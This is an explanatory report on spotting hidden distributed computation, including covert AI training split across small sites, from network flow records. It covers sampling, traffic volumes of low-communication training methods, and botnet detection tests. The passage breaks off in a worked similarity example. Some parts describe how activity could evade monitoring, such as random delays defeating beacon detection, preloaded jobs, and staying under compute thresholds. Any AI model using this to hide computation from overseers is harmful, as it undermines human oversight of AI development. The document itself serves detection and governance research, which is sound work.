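# Detecting distributed computation from its network traffic

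## What a network observer sees, and the argument from coordination

A distributed computation is a task split among many machines, which may be in one building or on several continents. Some of these projects are public. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*). Others are hidden. Criminals run them on other people's infected computers, and AI policy researchers now ask whether a developer could secretly train a large AI model across many small, scattered sites. Machines that share a task usually have to pass data to one another, so an observer somewhere along the way may be able to detect the computation from its traffic, without access to the machines.

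### Packets and addresses

Data crosses the internet in packets, small blocks that routers forward one by one. Each packet has a header and a payload. The header holds the information needed to deliver the packet: the sender's and recipient's IP addresses, a protocol number, and two port numbers that identify the program at each end. The payload is the data itself, such as part of a web page or film.

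Several machines can share one IP address. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home network, and rewrites outgoing packets so that they all carry the household's single public address. Internet service providers often add a second layer of the same kind, putting many subscribers behind one shared address. They do this because IPv4, the older form of address, allows only 4.3 billion combinations, and the registries ran through their free stock by the early 2010s. A single IPv4 address may now represent hundreds or even thousands of users, according to *One IP address, many users*, an article by Giotsas and Fayed for the network company Cloudflare.

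An observer's vantage point, the place on the network from which they watch, determines which devices they can tell apart. Inside the home, the laptop and the thermostat have separate addresses. Just outside the home router, they share one address, and beyond the provider's own address translation, the household shares an address with its neighbours.

### From packets to flow records

Copying every packet on a fast link takes expensive equipment and a lot of storage, so network operators mostly keep summaries of flows. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013) defines a flow as a set of packets that pass a vantage point during some interval and share certain properties. Traditionally, these are the source address, destination address, source port, destination port and transport protocol. Packets that share all five belong to one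 direction of one conversation between two programs.

*Flow Monitoring Explained*, by Hofstede, Čeleda and colleagues, describes how a router builds the summary. The router keeps a table of flows in progress. When a packet arrives, the router looks for a row with the same five values. If it finds a match, it adds one to the row's packet count and the packet's size to the byte count; otherwise it opens a new row. A row is complete when the connection closes or when no packet has arrived for a set time, typically between 15 seconds and 5 minutes. The router then sends the row to a storage computer as a flow record. It also sends records for long connections at intervals of 2 to 30 minutes, restarting the counters each time, so a download that lasts all night produces many records.

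The table below shows an invented record with the nine fields that Hofstede and colleagues list as the usual minimum.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 March 2026, 02:10:07.170 | Time of the first packet |
| End | 4 March 2026, 02:10:10.370 | Time of the last packet, 3.2 seconds later |
| Source address | 192.0.2.17 | The sender, here a household's public address |
| Destination address | 198.51.100.40 | The recipient, here a rented server |
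| Source port | 51544 | A temporary number for the sending program |
| Destination port | 443 | The customary port for encrypted web traffic |
| Protocol | 6 | TCP, the protocol for reliable delivery |
| Packets | 40 | Packets sent in this direction |
| Bytes | 6,000 | Total size, or 150 bytes per packet |

The server's reply would appear in a second record, with the addresses and ports swapped. From the first record, an analyst learns that something in the household sent a small amount of data to a particular server in the middle of the night. Port 443 suggests a web connection, but port numbers are only a convention, and any program can use any port.

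Flow records began as a by-product. Cisco's routers kept a table of flows to forward packets faster, and engineers saw only later that the table was worth exporting. Cisco patented the technology, NetFlow, in 1996, and NetFlow's ninth version became the basis of IPFIX, the open standard of 2013. Hofstede and colleagues measured one day of traffic between a Dutch university and the national research network, and found that flow records took up roughly one two-thousandth of the original 2.1 terabytes. They also cite a survey in which 70% of network operators had equipment that could export flows. Many operators can therefore already collect the data used in the kind of detection discussed here.

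### Content and metadata

Nothing in the table comes from a payload. The content of a communication is what the parties send each other, and its metadata is everything else an observer can record about it, such as who communicated with whom, when, for how long and how much data passed. A flow record consists of metadata. The size and spacing of individual packets are also metadata, but these details are lost when packets are combined into a flow record.

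Reading payloads is called deep packet inspection. *Detecting Botnets and Unknown Network Attacks in Big Traffic Data* (Sacramento, Medeiros and colleagues, 2020) argues that it suits internet providers badly because their main links carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second, too much to read through, and because most payloads are now encrypted. Flow records need less processing and intrude less on customers. However, IPFIX lets operators add fields of their choice, and some equipment now reads payloads to fill them. Hofstede and colleagues warn that this is reducing the privacy advantage of flow records.

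### What sampling loses

On busy links even the summary is too much work, because the router has to examine every packet to update its table. Operators then let it examine only one packet in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand. An analyst can still estimate totals well, by multiplying the counts from a random one-in-a-thousand sample by a thousand, for example, but sampling can miss short flows entirely. If the router picks one packet in N at random, it misses every packet of a k-packet flow with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. For the 40 packets of the invented record, this probability is 1.5% at one in ten, 67% at one in a hundred and 96% at one in a thousand. At any of these rates, the router will almost certainly sample at least one packet from a transfer of 100,000.

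*Investigating the Effect of Traffic Sampling on Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Alikhanov, Jang and colleagues, 2021) measured the loss on a public collection of recorded attacks. Sampling at those three rates hid 20%, 50% and 80% of the flows, and short flows tended to disappear first. The remaining flows also lose detail. At one packet in 2,048, a rate that Hofstede and colleagues use as an example, an operator expects at most one packet from any flow, and a one-packet record has no duration or meaningful size. A router that takes exactly every thousandth packet can also systematically over-count or under-count periodic traffic, although this matters less on a link that mixes the traffic of many users.

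Repetition makes up for part of what sampling loses. Suppose the household in the example contacts the same server every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. If the observer samples one packet in a thousand, about six of those contacts would show up in the records, and the chance that none does is about 0.3%. The observer would learn that the household contacts the server, but the ten-minute rhythm would be much harder to detect.

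In *A Haystack Full of Needles*, Saidi, Mandalari and colleagues (2020) found something similar at a European provider with over 15 million subscriber lines. They sent the traffic of 96 household devices, including cameras, smart speakers and kettles, through one subscriber line and compared the traffic leaving the line with the provider's sampled NetFlow data. In an average hour, the provider's data contained about 16% of the server addresses the devices had contacted, but at least one packet from about two thirds of the devices. The busiest servers were far easier to see than the rest, and most devices contacted at least one of them. These figures measure only whether the devices' traffic was visible. The researchers already knew which device had sent each packet, which an ordinary observer would have to work out.

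### Botnets, command and control, and peer-to-peer networks

Much of the research on finding coordinated machines concerns botnets. A botnet is a set of devices that one operator controls through malicious software, usually without their owners' knowledge. *BotMiner*, by Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, defines it as a "coordinated group of malware instances" under common control. Operators use botnets to send spam, steal identities, fake clicks on advertisements, and flood websites with traffic until they stop working. A botnet is also a pool of computing power, so it serves as a model for hidden computation in general.

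Command and control is the channel through which the operator instructs the machines and receives their results. In the classic arrangement, every machine logs in to one chat server or visits one web server for instructions. This is simple and fast, but shutting down the server disconnects the infected computers from the operator and from each other.

Some operators therefore turned to peer-to-peer networks, whose members pass data directly to one another without a central server. In the Storm botnet, which Gu and colleagues use as their example, the operator published command files within such a network, and each infected machine repeatedly queried its neighbours for them using agreed search keys. File-sharing programs and cryptocurrencies also use this design, which is not criminal in itself. Kryś and colleagues describe a version for AI training in which machines can join without anyone's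 approval, synchronise directly with their peers and carry on when one of them fails. In 2025 no training system was fully decentralised in this sense, though some developers were aiming for it.

The traffic of home computers passes through the equipment of internet service providers. In *Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (2012), Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, three engineers at the American provider Comcast, consider providers uniquely placed both to observe botnets and to warn customers whose machines are part of one.

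### The coordination signature

A coordination signature is the pattern of timing, volume and contacts that a set of machines leaves on the network because they work on one task. It is a property of the set rather than of any one machine. The invented record above is unremarkable, and one machine that repeats it every ten minutes is hardly more interesting. If three hundred households all did so, exchanging the same few kilobytes with the same server, their traffic would be a candidate, but they might also just own the same brand of thermostat. Flow records don't show why the traffic matches, so an analyst has to infer whether the machines are working on one task.

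Thermostats are a realistic alternative explanation for traffic that looks coordinated. Saidi and colleagues found that the set of servers a household device contacts over time is distinctive enough to identify it, and they used these sets to recognise products from 31 of the 40 manufacturers they studied. The method failed for devices whose servers shared large facilities with unrelated services. Their result supports the idea that contacts alone can identify a kind of machine, but running the same software does not mean that devices are working on a common task.

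Volume is one part of a coordination signature, but the volume may be tiny. In *Botnet Detection Based on Network Behavior*, Strayer, Lapsely and colleagues mixed the traffic of a small test botnet into records from a university campus, then removed all bulk transfers because commands to a botnet are brief. This cut the data from 786,629 flows to 763,125 and kept all 42 flows that carried the botnet's commands. They had built the botnet themselves, modelling it on a real one that took its commands by chat, so the test shows how light control traffic can be. It has no bearing on computations whose machines must exchange large results. Heavy traffic can also occur without coordination, as when a household streams gigabytes of films in an evening.

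Strayer and colleagues distinguish a botnet's attacks from the mechanism behind them. An operator builds and maintains a botnet independently of its use, and it can sit idle for any length of time before it sends its first spam message. BotMiner, the detection system that Gu and colleagues built, has one part that records "who is talking to whom" and another that records "who is doing what", meaning acts such as spamming or scanning other computers for weaknesses. It flags only machines that resemble each other in both respects. Gu and colleagues required both because ordinary chat and file-sharing programs can communicate much as a botnet does. A hidden computation that attacks nobody would produce only the communication patterns, so success rates from botnet research apply to it only to the extent that they rest on communication alone.

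### The argument in five premises

The case for finding dispersed computation through its traffic rests on five premises.

1. The parts of a dispersed computation must exchange data. Each machine needs instructions and input, its results have to reach someone, and in many tasks the machines also need one another's intermediate results.

2. The exchange has a distinctive pattern. The machines leave a coordination signature that differs from the traffic of the same number of machines in unrelated use.

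3. The pattern survives encryption and decentralised design. Encryption hides the payloads, and a peer-to-peer layout removes the central server at which all contacts would meet. The premise is that timing, volume and contacts still give the group away.

4. Someone is placed to see the pattern and permitted to look. That takes a vantage point which enough of the traffic crosses, or several vantage points whose owners share what they record. For AI training split among several cloud companies, Kryś and colleagues think detection might be possible from the volume of data and the addresses that each pool of machines contacts, but expect it to be difficult unless the companies share information.

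5. The observer can find the pattern without flagging too many innocent machines. Livingood and colleagues ask for a relatively low rate of false alarms even in the modest case of a provider that warns its own customers, because customers who receive mistaken warnings stop trusting them.

The conclusion depends on all five. Whether each one holds can vary with the kind of computation and with where the observer is, such as at a home router or a distant exchange.

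A sixth claim, that traffic is better evidence of hidden computation than energy use, often accompanies them. It is logically separate, since traffic could be poor evidence and still be better than energy use. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) gives the reasoning. The largest data centres use so much power and land that the electricity grid and satellite images reveal them. A developer who wanted to avoid regulation could split the same hardware among many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, and link them over ordinary internet connections. If all the sites stayed below the regulator's monitoring threshold, Rahman argues, neither heat nor electricity use would expose them, and enforcement would have to rely on network monitoring and in-person inspections.

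## How much data dispersed machines must exchange

Premise 1 is that the parts of a dispersed computation must exchange data. This is nearly always true in a weak sense, because someone has to send out the job and collect the answer. But detection is possible only if the machines exchange enough data, often enough, for an observer to notice, and whether they do depends on the task. For the same amount of arithmetic, some of the workloads described here move over 100,000 times as much data as others.

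The communication-to-computation ratio is the number of bytes exchanged per unit of computing done. A convenient unit is a quadrillion (10^15) arithmetic operations, about what a high-end AI chip completes in a second or two. The ratio and the speed of the machine together determine the traffic:

average traffic (bytes per second) = bytes per operation × operations per second

A fast machine can therefore produce heavy traffic at a low ratio, and a slow machine may produce hardly any at a high one.

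### Jobs made of independent pieces

SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial life, split its data into pieces that volunteers' computers could analyse separately. Anderson, Cobb and colleagues (2002) reported in *SETI@home* that, for one piece, a computer downloaded 350 kilobytes, performed 3.9 trillion operations over about ten hours on a 500 MHz Pentium II, and returned about one kilobyte. That is 90 megabytes of traffic per quadrillion operations, but the computer was so slow that its traffic averaged only 78 bits per second. A graphics processor doing ten trillion operations per second would finish the same piece in 0.4 seconds and would need about 7 megabits per second to run continuously.

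Folding@home gives its volunteers longer jobs. Its peak throughput was 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). That is about 9 trillion operations per second for each of the project's roughly 280,000 graphics processors, ignoring the ordinary processors that also took part. The size of a work unit varies with the protein. If a unit took four hours and moved 100 megabytes in total, each graphics processor would exchange 0.8 megabytes per quadrillion operations, and its traffic would average 56 kilobits per second.

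Mining pools exchange even less data. Their members search for a number that gives a block of cryptocurrency transactions a small enough hash, which is a fixed-length value that nobody can predict without computing it from the block's data. The pool sends each miner a job containing parts of the block's header, such as the previous block's hash and a timestamp. The miner's machine generates the candidate numbers itself and reports only "shares", near misses that prove how much work it is doing. In Stratum, the protocol that pools commonly use, a job takes one or two kilobytes and a share takes one or two hundred bytes.

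Suppose a Bitcoin machine computes 100 trillion hashes per second, receives two jobs a minute and reports a share every ten seconds. Each minute, it computes six quadrillion hashes and exchanges about 4.5 kilobytes, or 600 bits per second. A faster machine would barely change the traffic, because pools make shares harder for fast miners so that reports keep arriving at a steady pace. However, the machine can't stay out of contact for long, because its current job becomes worthless whenever anyone finds a block, which happens about every ten minutes on Bitcoin.

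For AI inference, the use of a trained model, the ratio of data exchanged to computation depends on whether the model fits on one machine. A language model processes text in tokens, which are pieces of about four characters. It performs about two operations per token for each of its parameters (the numbers set during training). A model with 72 billion parameters therefore performs about 144 billion operations for about four bytes of text, or 28 kilobytes per quadrillion operations. Sending each token of the answer in a separate packet could raise this to a megabyte or more.

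If the operator splits the same model in two and puts the halves in different places, the intermediate results must travel over the network between them. A model that represents each token internally as 8,192 two-byte numbers must send 16 kilobytes per token, about 4,000 times the size of the token's text.

### Training in lockstep

Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the computer runs a batch of text through the model and works out the gradient, which lists the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would improve the model's predictions. In ordinary data-parallel training, each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes its own batch. The machines then average their gradients before any of them takes the next step, so each machine must send and receive a message as large as the model at every step.

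If each machine training the same 72-billion-parameter model processes 393,216 tokens per step, it performs 1.7 × 10^17 operations per step, at about six operations per parameter per token. At four bytes per parameter, it sends 288 gigabytes and receives the same amount, for a combined 3.4 gigabytes per quadrillion operations. Larger batches lower this ratio because the gradient stays the same size no matter how many tokens the machine processes.

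Home internet connections are too slow for this exchange of data. Epoch AI estimates that if DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, were trained over links with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each step would take about eight days to synchronise and the whole training run would take about 5,000 years.

Other ways of dividing a model make different demands. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025), a working draft for the internet's main standards body, compares them by data volume and tolerable delay. Data-parallel training moves a great deal of data but tolerates delays of several hundred milliseconds. Placing successive layers of the model on different machines moves less data but tolerates only tens of milliseconds. Splitting individual layers across machines moves a lot of data and tolerates only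 tens of microseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about two kilometres in ten microseconds, so machines that share a layer have to be close together. A developer who disperses training over long distances will therefore usually keep each such group of machines at a single site and synchronise the sites with one another.

### Lower bounds and their limits

Computer scientists have proved that some tasks require a minimum amount of communication. Yao founded this field, communication complexity, with *Some Complexity Questions Related to Distributive Computing* (1979). In his model, two parties each hold part of the input and together compute a function of the whole. Yao counted only the bits they exchange in the worst case and ignored local computation.

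Two parties who each hold a string of n bits must exchange at least n bits to determine with certainty whether their strings are equal. Suppose two different strings, x and y, led to the same conversation when both parties held x and when both held y. Then a party holding x and a party holding y would also produce that conversation, and would wrongly conclude that their strings were equal. Each of the 2^n possible strings therefore needs its own conversation, which takes at least n bits. If the parties accept a tiny chance of error, they can compare short random fingerprints of their strings and exchange only roughly log n bits. If they only need to know whether the total number of ones is even, one party can send a single bit.

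So the bound depends on the function and the tolerance for error, and it assumes that neither party has the other's input. Two machines that each hold all the data can compute any function of it without communicating. Model training can come close to this case, because a trillion tokens of text take up about four terabytes, which fits on one large disk. A single machine could in principle train the whole model without communicating, though it would take much longer. Developers spread training over many machines to save time, and those machines then have to communicate.

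Arjevani and Shamir (2015), in *Communication Complexity of Distributed Convex Learning and Optimization*, studied a problem closer to training. Several machines hold different data and look for the parameters that minimise their average error. In each round, a machine may send about as many numbers as there are parameters. For a broad class of algorithms and a well-behaved family of error functions, the number of rounds grows at least in proportion to

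√(δ/λ) × log(1/ε)

δ measures how much the machines' error functions differ, λ is how sharply the error curves upwards around its minimum, and ε is the remaining error that the user will accept. The bound holds even if each machine has unlimited computing power, so machines with very different data have to keep exchanging information.

This result gives only limited support to premise 1. It concerns the worst case among convex (bowl-shaped) functions, and the error function of a neural network is not convex. The bound also weakens as δ shrinks, and a developer can make δ small by shuffling the data before distributing it. No theorem of this kind sets a useful minimum for the traffic of language-model training, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

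### Low-communication training

In low-communication training, separate machines each train a copy of the same model, with many steps between exchanges of compressed updates.

1. Every machine starts with the same parameters.
2. It trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. These are the local steps.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference, called the pseudo-gradient, sums up all H steps in the form of a single one.
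4. It compresses the pseudo-gradient.
5. The machines exchange their pseudo-gradients and average them.
6. Each machine applies the average to the parameters from step 1, and the next round begins.

In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed that this works for language models, at first without the compression. They trained a model of 150 million parameters with eight workers, each of which could be a whole cluster of chips, and set H to 500. The model did slightly better than one trained by data-parallel training with the same computing and data (a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30, where lower means better predictions), with one five-hundredth of the communication. Perplexity was only 2.9% higher with 1,000 local steps than with 50.

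DiLoCo made the exchanges rarer, but each one was still as large as the model. Later methods shrink the message too. Quantisation stores each number in fewer bits. Sparsification sends only the largest values, along with their positions. Error feedback keeps whatever a machine did not send and adds it to the next round's update, so that small changes eventually get through. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, combined all three with local steps in a method called SparseLoCo. They compared it with other methods on a model of 512 million parameters and eight workers. Multiplying their message sizes by the number of exchanges gives the total that each worker's messages amount to over a whole training run:

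| Method | Size of one message | Exchanges | Total | Final loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,500 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo, 15 local steps | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 15 local steps | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |

SparseLoCo cut the total data exchanged almost 900-fold with hardly any loss of quality. DeMo instead exchanges very small messages at every step. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes a version that sends only the positions and signs of the largest components while the machines work on the next step. Its traffic would be frequent and light, unlike DiLoCo's rare, heavy bursts.

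In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues at Google (2025) shrink those bursts by dividing the model into fragments and synchronising them in turn. With 100 local steps and two fragments, for example, one fragment is sent at steps 100 and 200 and the other at 150 and 250. Training continues while the data travel, and each number sent takes four bits. In simulations, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while data-parallel training needed 100 to 300. The requirement stayed roughly constant as the model grew from one billion to 100 billion parameters, because a larger model spends longer computing each step, which leaves more time for the transfer.

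These savings have limits. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a reproduction that overlapped training and communication but omitted the fragments became unstable and failed after about 500 to 900 steps.

In Streaming DiLoCo, the workers still have to keep pace with one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement too. Each site keeps training while it sends fragments of the model to a central synchroniser, which combines whatever arrives within a short waiting period and sends back the result. The model is divided into 24 fragments of roughly equal size, and each site sends one at every step, so the traffic is almost continuous. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for data-parallel training.

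*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a real model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training ran more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same kind of connection. The paper calls this comparison somewhat contrived, since a company planning conventional training across regions would reserve more bandwidth.

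### Covenant-72B in numbers

The clearest published example of low-communication training over ordinary internet links is Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model that Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained with SparseLoCo. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants contributed at some point. The model scored about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. Each participant, or peer, ran at least eight Nvidia B200 chips and exchanged updates with the others through cloud storage.

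In each round, a peer takes 30 local steps, each on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens. It therefore processes 11.8 million tokens per round, which takes 5.1 × 10^18 operations at six operations per parameter per token.

**Upload.** The peer divides its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each. Each value takes 2 bits, and its position in the block takes 12 bits, since 2^12 is 4,096. For 72 billion parameters, the peer sends 1.1 billion values, which total 2.0 gigabytes with their positions. The full pseudo-gradient at 32 bits per value would take 288 gigabytes, or 146 times as much.

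Each contributing peer downloaded the other contributors' updates. A round had 16.9 contributors on average and at most 20, so each of them downloaded about 31 gigabytes in an average round and 37 in a round with 20.

**Time.** Computing took 20 minutes and communication 70 seconds, so the peer spent 5.5% of each round communicating.

Averaged over the full 1,270-second round, the peer uploads 12 megabits per second and downloads about 200. In a day it would complete 68 rounds, sending 134 gigabytes and receiving about 2.1 terabytes. It performs 2.6 billion operations per byte uploaded, or about 150 million per byte if downloads are counted too. Training text adds only about 47 megabytes per round, at four bytes per token. Without local steps or compression, the peer would have to upload 58 gigabits per second to keep the same pace.

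Lidin and colleagues give the 70 seconds for peers limited to 500 megabits per second downstream and 110 upstream, but at those speeds the upload alone would take 143 seconds and a full round's downloads about ten minutes. If the limits were in megabytes per second, the transfers would take about a minute and a half, much closer to the reported time. The averages above don't depend on the limits, but the peak download rate does. An observer of this peer's connection would see either a download of several gigabits per second for about a minute or a slower one lasting about ten minutes.

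The methods have improved quickly since INTELLECT-1, an earlier run. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) presents the first language model of ten billion parameters trained across the globe, using DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit values. Lidin and colleagues report that its machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then synchronised for 8.3 minutes. Covenant-72B was seven times larger, but each peer's update was about a fifth the size of INTELLECT-1's.

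Sarfi and colleagues' results suggest that a developer whose machines stayed silent for much longer, even for days, would have to send larger messages. With 15 local steps between exchanges, the best results came from sending about 3% of the values. The best share rose to about 12% with 50 steps, 25% with 100 and 50% with 250. In each case, this averages 0.2% to 0.25% of the parameters per local step. Covenant-72B sent about 0.05% per step, so a developer can send less by accepting a somewhat worse model. These results come from one small model and one family of methods, and a better algorithm could beat them, but they indicate that exchanging data less often does not by itself reduce the total amount sent.

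Adding machines also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI estimates that going from one DiLoCo worker to eight has the same effect as cutting the computing budget by a factor of 1.5, and that training with 10,000 workers might need six times the computing of a centralised run.

The table ranks the workloads by communication-to-computation ratio, counting traffic in both directions. The figures for Folding@home, mining and inference depend on the assumptions given above, and the two inference rows also assume 1,000 tokens per second.

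| Workload | Bytes per 10^15 operations | Operations per byte | Average traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel training, 72 billion parameters | 3.4 GB | 0.3 million | 115 Gbit/s |
| Inference, model cut between two sites | 110 MB | 9 million | 130 Mbit/s |
| SETI@home, computer of about 2000 | 90 MB | 11 million | 78 bit/s |
| Covenant-72B, one peer | 6.5 MB | 150 million | 210 Mbit/s |
| Folding@home, one graphics processor | 0.8 MB | 1.25 billion | 56 kbit/s |
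| Inference, whole model at one site | 28 KB | 36 billion | 32 kbit/s |
| Bitcoin mining in a pool | 750 bytes (per 10^15 hashes) | Over 1 trillion hashes | 600 bit/s |

SETI@home has a higher ratio of communication to computation than Covenant-72B, but it produced less than a millionth of the traffic because its computers were so much slower. An observer sees only the traffic, which is the ratio multiplied by the computing speed.

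### Two extreme cases

At one extreme, the operator loads the whole job in advance. For example, a thousand machines could arrive with a program and an encrypted file on their disks. Each machine tries its own range of possible keys for a month and then reports whether it found the right one, which takes one bit. If a machine reports only when it finds the key, 999 of the machines never send anything.

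In practice, sending even one bit requires a connection, and setting up an encrypted one takes a few kilobytes, so the successful machine would leave an ordinary-looking flow record. That one record is far too little for an observer to reconstruct a group of a thousand machines. This method works because the machines don't need one another's results and the answer is short. It would not suit fast training, where the machines depend on one another throughout and someone has to collect the resulting file, which is 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

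At the opposite extreme, the exchange of packets is itself the computation. *Parasitic Computing* (Barabási, Freeh and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which web servers on three continents helped solve a logic puzzle without their owners' knowledge. Each packet's header contains a checksum, a number that the recipient uses to check that the data arrived intact. The researchers put a candidate solution in the body of each packet and set the checksum to the value that only a correct solution would produce. Servers discarded packets with wrong candidates as corrupted, so only a correct candidate reached the web software, which sent a reply because it couldn't interpret the request.

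The servers did real computing, but very little. Checking a packet takes roughly one addition for every two bytes, so a quadrillion operations would need about two petabytes of traffic. Preparing and sending the packets took the researchers more work than the additions saved, as they acknowledged. Premise 1 therefore holds completely for parasitic computing, but nobody would have a practical reason to use the technique on a large scale.

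### Where the premise holds

Premise 1 is strongest when a developer spreads training over several sites and wants the result soon. The sites need one another's updates, and even Covenant-72B, which communicated relatively little, moved more than two terabytes a day through each peer. But this volume depends on current algorithms and the developer's schedule, and no known law fixes it. One peer working alone at the same pace could have processed all of Covenant-72B's text in about three and a half years without exchanging any updates.

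Inference requires sites to exchange a lot of data when the model is split between them. When the whole model fits at one site, only text has to travel, and an operator with a prepared list of questions could even load them in advance and collect the answers on a disk. Volunteer computing and pooled mining need some contact, but on a typical connection the volume would not stand out among video calls and software updates, so an observer has to look at who contacts whom and how regularly. Searches that can be loaded in advance and return short answers produce almost no traffic to monitor.

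## What marks the traffic of machines under common control

Premise 2 is that machines working on one task leave a distinctive pattern. Researchers have studied this most in botnets, because they can capture the malicious program, run it and record exactly what it sends.

Operators who control machines through a central server do so in one of two styles. In the push style, the machines stay connected and receive each instruction as soon as the operator sends it. In the pull style, they connect at intervals to read a command file. *BotSniffer* (Gu, Zhang and Lee, 2008) cites a botnet whose machines checked every five seconds.

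### Four marks

Detection methods rely on four marks, alone or in combination.

- **Regular timing**, or beaconing: one machine contacts the same destination at nearly constant intervals, so the gaps between contacts vary little compared with their average.
- **Similarity between machines**: the traffic of two machines has nearly the same measurements, such as bytes per contact or packets per connection, whatever the destination and time of day.
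- **Simultaneous response**: several machines do the same thing within a short time window, as they would after receiving the same instruction.
- **Shared contacts**: several machines communicate with the same address, or with addresses from the same small set.

An observer can look for regular timing in a single machine's traffic. Finding the other three marks requires comparing traffic from at least two machines, or comparing one machine's traffic with a recording of a known infection. A botnet doesn't have to show all four marks. Push-style machines don't need to beacon, and machines in a peer-to-peer botnet may not all contact the same server.

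### Testing for regular timing

The simplest test for beaconing measures how much the gaps between contacts vary. It breaks down if the program makes several requests per visit, or if the machine's owner sometimes visits the same site. Gu and colleagues therefore used autocorrelation, which compares a series of measurements with a delayed copy of itself. They cut time into equal windows and recorded the packets and bytes in each. For a delay of d windows, the autocorrelation is

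R(d) = Σ (X(t) − μ)(X(t − d) − μ) / Σ (X(t) − μ)²

where X(t) is the traffic in window t and μ is its average. If a machine calls its server every five minutes and each window lasts one minute, R(d) peaks at delays of 5, 10 and 15. Ordinary browsing produces few such peaks.

The test detected five of the six web-controlled botnets that the researchers had built to evaluate it. It still detected four of them when the researchers varied each delay by up to 10% and added stray packets. It missed the botnet whose machines waited a random time of up to ten minutes before each visit.

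The test also picked out harmless programs. In three recordings of campus traffic, each between one and three hours long, it flagged 52 of 7,289 web servers, or 0.7%. The causes included Gmail checking for new messages, browser toolbars, and two computers that repeatedly checked a website for the next bus time. Regular timing shows that a program rather than a person is making the contacts, but programs also generate a lot of innocent traffic.

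### BotSniffer: the same server, the same response

The main part of BotSniffer uses the other three marks. It works in four steps.

1. It puts all machines that contact the same server address and port into one group.
2. In each time window, it checks whether any machine in the group is responding to a possible command. A response can be a chat message or a suspicious activity, such as scanning other computers, sending spam or downloading a program.
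3. If more than half the group responds, it counts the responders as a "dense crowd". For chat messages, a stricter version asks whether more than half of all pairs of messages are alike, judging by the two-character fragments they share.
4. It adds up the evidence from successive windows until it can decide.

The last step is a sequential probability ratio test, which stops taking observations as soon as it has enough to decide. Let θ₁ be the probability of a dense crowd if the group is a botnet, and θ₀ the probability if it is not. The score starts at zero. Each dense crowd raises it by ln(θ₁/θ₀), and each sparse crowd adds ln((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀)), which is negative. If α is the tolerated false alarm rate and β is the tolerated miss rate, BotSniffer raises an alarm when the score reaches ln((1 − β)/α) and clears the group when it falls to ln(β/(1 − α)).

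In their experiments, Gu and colleagues set α to 0.5% and β to 1%, which puts the two limits at 5.29 and −4.60. If θ₁ is 0.8 and θ₀ is 0.2, each dense crowd adds 1.39 and each sparse one subtracts 1.39. Four dense crowds in a row are enough to raise an alarm, and a real botnet takes about six rounds on average.

BotSniffer detected all eight botnets in the test. Five were small networks of four or five machines that the researchers had set up, and three were recordings of real botnets. On 189 days of ordinary chat traffic, it wrongly flagged 11 of 6,848 servers, or 0.16%. All 11 came from a variant that judges a single machine by the chat messages it receives. Several people triggered one of these false alarms by sending rows of "@" signs to the same channel at about the same time. The group test raised no false alarms on the chat traffic or on five recordings of all campus traffic, each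 lasting between ten minutes and five hours.

The group test also detected the web-controlled botnet whose random waiting times had defeated autocorrelation, but it relied on the infected machines visibly scanning or sending spam. BotSniffer could detect the chat botnets from their messages alone, but it had to read the contents, which encryption would have hidden.

### An example with five machines

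The invented figures below show how such a calculation works on flow records. Five machines contact one server, and an observer averages three measurements for each machine over a day.

| Machine | Seconds between contacts | Bytes sent per contact | Bytes received per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| B | 600 | 500 | 1,000 |
| C | 750 | 400 | 1,000 |
| D | 600 | 400 | 1,250 |
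| E | 3,000 | 2,000 | 50,000 |

To compare two machines, the observer divides the smaller value by the larger for each of three measurements and averages the ratios, which gives a score of 1 if the machines' values are identical.

- A and C: (600/750 + 400/400 + 1,000/1,000) / 3 = (0.8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.93
- B and C: (600/750 + 400/500 + 1,000/1,000) / 3 = (0.8 + 0.8 + 1) / 3 = 0.87
- A and E: (600/3,000 + 400/2,000 + 1,000/50,000) / 3 = (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.02) / 3 = 0.14

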